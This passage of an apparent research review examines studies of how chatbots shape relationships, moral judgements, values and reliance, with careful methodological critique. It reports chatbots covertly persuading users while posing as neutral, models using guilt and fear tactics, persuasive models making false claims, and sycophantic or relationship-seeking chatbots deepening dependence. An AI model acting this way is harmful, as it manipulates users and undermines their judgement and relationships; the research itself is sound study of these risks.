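The same willingness to follow advice could help people if the advice is sound. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for people with relationship problems. Amanda is GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It has to reflect what the person says, show empathy, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least the first ten exchanges. Of the 258 participants, 130 talked to Amanda about a problem with their partner. The other 128 spent up to 20 minutes writing about a recent disagreement, partly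 from the viewpoint of a neutral outsider who wants the best for everyone involved.

Over the next two weeks, both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, which included relationship satisfaction, communication and distress about the problem. The improvements between the start and the follow-up were modest (d = 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.43 for distress). Amanda's only advantage over the writing task was that, straight after the session, its users reported less of a pattern in which their partner presses for a discussion and they withdraw. This advantage was no longer significant two weeks later.

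These results don't establish that Amanda helped anyone. The trial had no untreated group, and people tend to sign up for help when a problem is at its worst, so many would have felt better two weeks later anyway. The researchers also left out people who did not finish. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025) reports their warning that this may exaggerate the benefits of both exercises, since those who dropped out may have found them unhelpful. If both exercises did help, the writing task helped as much as Amanda did, without any AI. It asked people to look at the quarrel from an outsider's perspective, which sycophantic replies tend to leave out.

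The trial also excluded people who reported domestic violence, frequent emotional abuse or recent suicidal thoughts. Even in this lower-risk group, the researchers identified three conversations with a possible safety concern, and Amanda explored only one of them. It did not follow up when a participant wrote about feeling "like just giving up".

Wan and Hwang's interviewees described benefits that the trials did not measure. They said that talking to AI first had calmed them down, made them think about their own part in a conflict and kept arguments from escalating. Some had learned enough from it to need it less. But the researchers recruited active AI users, so people who had given up on it after a bad experience were unlikely to take part. The interviewees also could not know how their arguments would have gone without AI. To find out, researchers could run a trial in which they assign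 couples either to consult a chatbot or to wait an hour before they talk, then ask both partners how the conversation went.

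## Whether conversations with AI change moral judgements and values

In the experiments on sycophantic replies, people became more convinced that they had been right in a quarrel, but the researchers asked them only immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the change lasted. A change in moral judgement that fades overnight matters only if the person acts on it before then, but one that lasts can turn into a grudge. A lasting change in values would have wider effects, because values guide choices in many situations.

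Some researchers look for changes in moral judgements and values by instructing a chatbot to change people's minds and measuring how far it succeeds. Others instruct the chatbot to recommend nothing and check whether people's priorities shift anyway.

### A chatbot instructed to change moral judgements

Five minutes of conversation can change a moral judgement for at least two weeks, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Each participant read eight descriptions of questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the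 acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. For the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had first rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and prohibited it from revealing which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it raised foreseeable harm, the duties of the wrongdoer's role and the number of people affected. To make them more lenient, it raised motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. Each of these can be a good reason, but the chatbot concealed its aim by presenting a one-sided selection of them as neutral.

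Participants' ratings moved toward the chatbot's position. Among the 26 returning participants who had heard it argue in both directions, average ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and those of the acts it excused fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Ratings of the four acts that participants had not discussed stayed at about 5.4 throughout. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those immediately after the conversation.

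The study measured moral judgements, not values, despite its title. Participants judged particular acts and never completed a values questionnaire. They also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, but the chatbot's influence on those ratings was weak and inconsistent. Overall, the punishment ratings shifted slightly straight after the conversation, and two weeks later there was no significant difference from the undiscussed acts. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions dealt only with immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. This explanation is reasonable, but if participants had come to care more about rules or tolerance in general, their views on punishment would probably have changed too.

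### How much of the shift is regression to the mean

The ratings would have moved somewhat toward the chatbot's position even without its arguments. As in the research on psychotherapy patients, people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one later (regression to the mean). This happens because a rating of 8 partly reflects temporary influences, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading, that are unlikely to recur. Here the effect looks just like persuasion, because the chatbot always argued for leniency when the rating was high and for strictness when it was low.

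The size of the effect depends on the retest correlation, which measures how well first ratings predict second ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly):

expected second rating = average + retest correlation × (first rating − average)

Suppose the average is 5.5, close to the figure for the undiscussed acts, and the correlation is 0.8. A rating of 7.5 would then fall to 5.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.1 without any persuasion, which is almost exactly the fall the researchers observed. A rating of 3.19 would rise to about 3.65, but the observed average was 4.44, so regression to the mean explains little more than a third of the movement towards strictness.

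The 0.8 is an assumption and may be too high over two weeks. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes a study by Helzer and colleagues, who asked people twice, at least eight days apart, about dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The correlation between people's average answers on the two occasions was 0.66. Single answers are usually less stable than averages, so the correlation for one rating of one act could be even lower.

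| Average rating of discussed acts | First | Straight after | Two weeks later | Regression alone, correlation 0.8 | Regression alone, correlation 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 3.65 | 3.98 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 7.10 | 6.82 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 7.08 | 6.81 |

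With a correlation of 0.66, regression alone would explain all of the leniency that remained after two weeks, but would leave about 0.7 points of the added strictness unexplained.

The steady average for the undiscussed acts does not rule out regression to the mean, because it mixes high and low first ratings, so falls from the top and rises from the bottom cancel out. Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for discussed acts, so regression adds up, but it counts rises as positive and falls as negative for undiscussed acts, so regression cancels out.

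The researchers reply to this objection in their supplementary material. They split the undiscussed acts by whether the first rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the discussed acts that started on the same side. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings did not change significantly in either group of undiscussed acts, but they did for the discussed acts (p = 0.045 for the difference in leniency and 0.008 for strictness). There is little regression over five minutes because people can remember the number they gave. This is fair evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect in both directions, although the result for leniency only just passes the 5% threshold.

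The reply is much less convincing about the two weeks that followed. Ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started high fell significantly (p = 0.005), while ratings of the acts the chatbot had excused stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, independently of regression. But it also means that the undiscussed ratings were moving toward the ones the chatbot had lowered, even though nobody had argued against them. To show that the leniency lasted, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the follow-up between discussed and undiscussed acts that both started high. Their supplementary test covers only the change from the second rating to the follow-up.

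People who have just discussed an act also have a reason to rethink it, while people who have been chatting about cats can simply repeat their earlier rating. Rethinking could make ratings regress toward the mean whichever way the chatbot argued. A chatbot that discussed the same acts without trying to persuade would have been a better comparison. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have removed the problem entirely, but the chatbot did this only when the first rating was exactly 5.

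The study therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot can make someone judge an act more harshly, and that some of this effect probably lasts for two weeks. It gives weaker evidence that a chatbot can make someone more lenient, and hardly any that the leniency lasts.

### Whether participants noticed

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but the ratings can't show this because nobody asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. Someone can notice that a friend is persuading her and still like him and find him convincing. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that has just discussed pets. And with 53 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the two chatbots made the same impression.

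Some participants may well have guessed the study's purpose, since they rated an act, spent five minutes on arguments about it and then rated it again, four times in under an hour. Those who guessed might have shifted a rating to be cooperative. This is less likely to explain the ratings they gave in an online form two weeks later.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but average donations did not differ between the conditions. People can therefore find an adviser convincing without the advice changing what the group does on average. The averages could still hide individual changes if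 some conversations encouraged giving and others discouraged it.

### How long other persuasion lasts

Experiments on factual and political beliefs are much larger than the Hong Kong study, but their results differ on how long the effects last. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, cited by Landes and colleagues, short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. The researchers found no significant change in that reduction two months later.

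Political persuasion seems to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues, for an average of nine minutes. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect, so someone who had moved 10 points on a 100-point scale would still be about 4 points from where they started. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model.

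The subject may explain why some effects last longer than others. Someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is flawed can remember the reason, and few people around them will argue the opposite. Political opinions face constant pressure from news, friends and party loyalties. A judgement about a partner is probably closer to the political case, since the person will soon hear the partner's side.

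Teng and colleagues suggest that the effects of AI persuasion may last longer than those of human persuasion, because earlier research found that people conform to others' opinions for no more than three days. But conformity experiments typically show people others' answers without discussion. A fair comparison would give a human persuader the same instructions as the AI and the same five minutes to talk.

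### Personalisation, facts and manipulative tactics

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that chatbots persuade people about politics by exploiting what they know about each user, which is a common worry. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, personal details raised the share of people who reported following the advice by about 4 percentage points. Personal details may matter more there because advice about a marriage has to fit that marriage, while an argument about tax policy can be the same for everyone. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

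Supplying information was the most persuasive strategy in political conversations. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots can easily persuade people by appealing to their values. However, some of the models' claims were false, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The woman who quarrelled with her partner would struggle to check a claim that most men who cancel three holidays never change.

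Reasons may matter more for moral questions than Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma suggested. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that came with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. In interviews, many participants who had seen the reasons described the AI as intellectually superior, knowledgeable about human ethical norms and free from emotional bias. The reasons may therefore have worked partly by making the AI seem like an authority, in which case participants were still deferring to it. The study used only 18 dilemmas, and its results may differ from Landes and colleagues' because the dilemmas were different.

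The largest recent study of manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without mentioning tactics and told it not to deceive.

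In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The openly manipulative instructions had a stronger effect in some other comparisons, such as in the supplement experiments, where they made people more likely to switch sides. Overall, how often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's views. The size of a change in someone's views therefore does not show whether a chatbot manipulated her.

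Changed beliefs also did not reliably lead to action. After the policy conversations, people were more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to give up part of a bonus for a matching cause. After the investment conversations, they were more likely to stake money, but the supplement conversations changed neither kind of commitment. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, because it would be unethical to manipulate people into real losses. The study took every measurement in the same session, so it can't show how long the changes lasted. Results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, which is a reason not to generalise from students in Hong Kong.

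### Biased writing assistants and the failure of warnings

A chatbot can also change people's views while it helps them write. In an early experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

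Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later tested whether a warning would help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which involved 2,582 people in total. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of it. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments, so the arguments alone do not explain the result.

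In the second experiment, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others right after it. Neither step reduced the shift in opinions. Most participants considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. These denials are better evidence that people were unaware of the influence than ratings of how likeable a chatbot is, because the researchers asked about influence directly.

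The failed warnings are a problem for the transparency test, which is whether an influence would survive if the person knew how it worked. This influence survived the warnings, even though the researchers had deliberately biased the suggestions. But a general warning is only partly transparent, because it does not tell people which arguments the assistant left out, and they may need those arguments to correct for the bias. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the shift would last or build up with repeated use.

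People also use chatbots to draft messages to partners and parents. If writing a one-sided essay about school tests can change someone's view of the tests, writing a one-sided message about a quarrel might change their view of the quarrel, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Chatbots instructed to recommend nothing

In all the experiments described so far, the AI had instructions to favour one side. A general assistant that answers the woman at midnight usually has no such instructions, and its developer may have told it to leave personal decisions to the user. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot like this still changes people's value priorities.

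In one study, 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers who had posted real dilemmas on Reddit. One stranger could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where his partner was happy. Another had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability but had signed a lease two hours away. In each case, a sensible adviser could favour either the person's own interests or their ties to others.

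Every participant completed three rounds, each with a different dilemma. After writing their advice in each round, they filled in a different third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with one portrait for each of Schwartz's nineteen values, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner", never to recommend anything and never to argue for particular values.

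The main outcome was a score for personal focus:

personal focus = average for Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement − average for Conservation and Self-Transcendence

A score of zero means that someone gives equal weight to both sides. In the first round, every group gave slightly more weight to the social side. The researchers then compared how far each chatbot group moved with how far a control group moved:

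effect = change in the chatbot group − change in the control group

Immediately after the conversation, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37), and the differences between the three chatbots were not significant. By the end of the third round, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was significant. The gap closed because scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group.

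The conversations shifted people's values mainly by raising the importance they gave to Self-Enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Their relative score for Self-Transcendence, which covers care for others, also fell, mainly because the scoring subtracts people's average rating across the whole questionnaire, and that average rose. Their actual ratings of Self-Transcendence values fell only slightly, by at most 0.20 points.

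### What the control group rules out

In the second round, the 50 people in the control group read a fixed passage of about 350 words that the researchers had built from the answers of all three chatbots. It appeared on the same screen, under the same label of "thinking partner", but they could not reply. Because the control group also saw the considerations laid out and knew that an AI had written them, neither factor alone can explain a difference between this group and the people who talked with a chatbot.

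The result could have other explanations. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while a live chatbot could raise new ones. The conversations also took longer, with a median difference of 3.7 minutes in the second round, and required people to put their thoughts into words. The study had no group that spent ten minutes talking with a relative or writing in a notebook, either of which might have had the same effect.

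It is also unclear why the shift went towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots caused it, since tests of the values that models express tend to find a Western, individualist slant. Another possibility is that thinking partners tend to ask what the person with the dilemma wants, which may bring his own goals to mind even when the partner doesn't favour them. Non-directive therapy has a similar problem, because reflecting a client's wishes back to her can amount to endorsing them.

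The researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so nobody knows whether the shift changed their advice. It might have made someone more likely to tell the carer to move out, or it might have appeared only on the questionnaire. Participants were also advising strangers. People discussing their own relationship might be harder to sway because they know the facts better, or easier because they talk for longer and reveal more.

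As in the other experiments, people's opinions of the chatbot did not reliably indicate how much it influenced them. Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and their ratings did not significantly predict whose priorities shifted.

### A shared direction without convergence

People whose values shift in the same direction don't necessarily become more alike. If three people have scores of −1, 0 and 1 and each gains 0.4, they are still exactly as far apart as before. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that the chatbot groups moved towards personal focus on average, but the participants did not come to rank their values more similarly.

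Their advice did not become more alike either. People reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. The conversations differed, so people borrowed different material. A company that checked only whether users' writing was becoming more uniform would have missed the shift in priorities.

By the third round, people in the chatbot groups did vary less than those in the control group on one measure, which was how sharply they distinguished important values from unimportant ones. This happened after the average shift had faded, and it did not involve agreement about which values came first. The study had 50 people in each group, so it could also have missed a small amount of convergence.

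Rahman and colleagues compared participants with one another and did not measure how close participants' values came to those of the chatbot they had talked to. Their study therefore did not test for value convergence as it is understood in psychotherapy, where patients move towards their own therapist's values.

### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

The two main experiments differ in how long the changes they found lasted. Teng and colleagues report changes that lasted two weeks, while the shift that Rahman and colleagues found was gone by the next task, in a session that typically took half an hour. Several differences between the experiments could each explain this apparent contradiction.

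Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time. If a participant had heard that the manager was under pressure to promote his relative, reading about the manager again could remind her of that argument. Some people may also have remembered roughly what number they gave. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits in every round, so nothing reminded participants of the earlier conversation. Their test was much harder, because the influence had to carry over to a different problem. Nobody has tested whether people who became stricter about the manager would also be stricter about a judge who tries a friend's case, or whether personal focus would rise again if people returned to the dilemma they had discussed.

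A verdict can also change while values stay the same. Suppose the woman learns that her partner's brother had nobody else to drive him to hospital. She may stop thinking that her partner treated her with contempt, but care about loyalty and independence exactly as much as before. The new fact stays relevant whenever she thinks about the quarrel, so her new verdict can last. Her value priorities depend more on what is on her mind when she makes a judgement, so they may shift when she considers a different problem.

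The chatbots also had different instructions, one to move people in a chosen direction and the others not to recommend anything. Part of the two-week effect is probably regression to the mean, which does not fade. The evidence therefore doesn't show that moral judgements are generally easier to change permanently than value priorities.

A shift that fades quickly is also easy to miss. If the woman decides to leave while independence seems most important to her, a researcher who asks about her values a week later may find nothing unusual, even though she has not reversed her decision.

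### Experiments that change values without AI

Psychologists were deliberately trying to change people's values long before chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), the review that Rahman and colleagues use as a benchmark, covers 25 of these experiments. Experimenters asked participants to reflect on their values, used reminders to bring a particular value to mind, or reminded participants of death. The effects were small to medium, and the review describes values as relatively stable but not immutable.

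The chatbot conversations had effects in the same range, even though their instructions named no values and set no direction. This is surprising, but less alarming than it sounds, because the earlier experiments show that people's reported priorities are fairly easy to shift for a short time, and that asking people to reflect on their values can be enough. Discussing a dilemma between ambition and family makes people think about both, whether they discuss it with an AI or a person.

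Lasting change seems to take more effort from the person. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv tested the 30-minute intervention whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. It was designed to strengthen benevolence, meaning care for the people close to one, and the paper's title indicates that participants persuaded themselves. The biased writing assistants may have worked the same way, since people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have written. If so, a chatbot that keeps asking the woman to explain why she needs more independence might change her values more than one that tells her she needs it, because she would be supplying the arguments herself. Researchers have not yet compared the two.

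## Effects of companion apps and repeated advice over weeks and months

Most of the experiments on decisions, moral judgements and values measured the effect of one conversation. But someone who finds a chatbot helpful after one quarrel will probably go back to it after the next, and fifty conversations won't necessarily have fifty times the effect of one. The total depends on how much of each effect remains when the next conversation starts. In a simple model, every conversation moves a person by the same amount, and the same share of any earlier movement remains each time. The total then levels off at

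total shift = shift from one conversation ÷ (1 − share that remains)

If none of a conversation's effect on a user remains by the next one, a year of conversations moves her no further than a single conversation does. If half remains, she ends up twice as far from where she started as after one conversation, and if nine-tenths remains, ten times as far. People may also get bored with a chatbot or come to trust it more, which would change the effect of each conversation. Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months to find out how much of the effect accumulates.

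### Whom people turn to for advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. The researchers chose topics involving behavior that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval of such behavior can do real harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral chatbot, the researchers used a model to remove approving phrases from the first draft of each reply, because language models tend to be sycophantic even without instructions to be.

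By the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between their ratings of the chatbot and of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than for people who used the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). But this difference appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like a preference formed within a few conversations than one that keeps growing. The researchers also have no comparable rating from before the trial, because the opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general.

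Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both chatbots, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. It statistically accounted for 59% of the difference in whom people wanted to ask, while feeling more certain of their own views did not explain the difference.

Many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the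 experiment measured first impressions.

A longer trial used ordinary ChatGPT, without any instruction to flatter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned people to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or topics of their own choice. They also assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

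Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report how this affected whom people chose to confide in. The trial is the last of four studies in their paper, but it has the same 981 participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Before and after the 28 days, participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could mark both a chatbot and a person.

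| Assigned topics | Would choose a chatbot: before | After | Would choose a person: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

All three groups used ChatGPT every day, but only the groups that could discuss personal matters became more eager to confide in it. This suggests that the subject of the conversations matters more than simply using a chatbot.

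However, the two groups already differed before the trial had any effect, which is a reason for caution. At that point, 31.6% of the personal group would choose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Dropout might explain the gap. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding those who had missed too many tasks or surveys. People who dislike confiding in a machine may have given up on daily personal conversations sooner than on conversations about history, which would leave a personal group that liked AI more from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, but this would not remove the bias if people who came to like the chatbot more were also more likely to stay.

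Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people discussed a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or another participant. Everyone first said which they would prefer, but the researchers assigned partners regardless. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

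The researchers conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. In the AI group, about 68% had already preferred an AI beforehand, so the share hardly changed. In the group that talked to a stranger, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People in that group also rated the stranger as much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). If the woman who quarrelled with her partner avoids other people because she fears their judgement, one good conversation with a person might change her mind.

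In another trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. On one day they planned a difficult conversation, and on another they thought about boundaries with someone who drained their energy. Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, after adjustment for their initial comfort with each.

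The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, describe this as reduced comfort with human advisers in two of their three groups. But their main analysis compares advisers with one another, so some of the difference could come from people growing more comfortable with the chatbot rather than less comfortable with their friends. The trial also had no group without AI.

These results all concern what people say they would do. Nobody checked whether participants who preferred the chatbot on a questionnaire later called their friends less often.

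### Attachment and dependence

A person is dependent on an AI system, in the sense relevant to undue influence, when relying on it weakens their own judgement or other relationships. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without being dependent in this sense if they still question its advice and talk to friends and family. Researchers mostly measure attachment because it is easier to ask about. For example, they ask whether people feel sad when a conversation ends.

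The most detailed study of attachment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose. While a language model produces a reply, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second list, called a steering vector, that represents the difference between warm, relationship-seeking replies and cold, formal ones. They then added a multiple of it to the model's state:

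steered state = original state + dose × steering vector

At a dose of 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At +1 it was most relationship-seeking, which included joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had personal experiences. At −1 it was most distant. Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector is hard for users to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

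For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics. Compared with the distant versions, the relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder at the end of conversations, on a 100-point scale, and made them feel 10 points better understood. The relationship-seeking versions raised reliance on the chatbot by only about 3 points, and people did not find them more helpful.

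As warmth increased, attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people are put off when a model claims human experiences, such as having had a childhood. The researchers also rated 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking over that period. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. If the trend has continued, newer models may be closer to +0.5, where attachment was strongest.

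The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can enjoy something less while wanting it more.

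The comparison may be too strong. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose a pleasant routine they don't depend on. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. But if both trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would show this combination.

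The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. It implies that one more person had this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one (about 4 in 100). For people who also discussed emotional rather than political topics, the figure was one in 11 (about 9 in 100).

At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. This is a useful check because it measures behaviour rather than ratings, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of conversations.

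People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics. For example, they were more likely to want to discuss problems with it between sessions or to act on its advice. The gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, which was the clearest sign of an effect building up over time. Some gap is expected, because a conversation about a marriage contains more advice to act on than one about government policy, but this doesn't obviously explain why the gap grew.

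### Repeated exposure and personalisation

Akbulut and colleagues designed a five-day trial to test whether people become more attached to a chatbot that remembers, for example, their marriage problems than to one that starts afresh every time. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events, work and values. The third group's chatbot received neither.

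In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot after each session and found it more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session on a 7-point scale, and neither kind of personalisation significantly affected this increase. Kirk and colleagues also gave some chatbots a memory. This had little effect on how much people liked them or on people's well-being, but it made people see the chatbot slightly more as a friend than a tool.

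Personalisation made people less willing to act on the chatbot's advice at first (d of about 0.4), although willingness rose in every group over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. However, people were also less willing to follow the memory-based chatbot's advice in the first session, when it had nothing to remember. The effect may therefore have come from the instructions for how to personalise rather than from the personal information. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, personal details slightly increased the share of people who reported following the advice, so the effect probably depends on how a developer uses them.

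The evidence that closeness increased from one session to the next is limited. Every participant had five conversations, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had fewer. Some participants may have rated the chatbot more highly because they got used to the task. The analysis also leaves out the roughly one in ten people who started but did not finish.

The trials' results also differ after the first week. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood over three weeks, but Kirk and colleagues found that people's sense of being understood by and connected to the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference.

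### Loneliness, well-being and heavy use

The best-known result of the 28-day ChatGPT trial is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. They required five minutes a day, the average was 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

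People who used ChatGPT more had chosen to do so, possibly because they were lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but this cannot account for events during the trial. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

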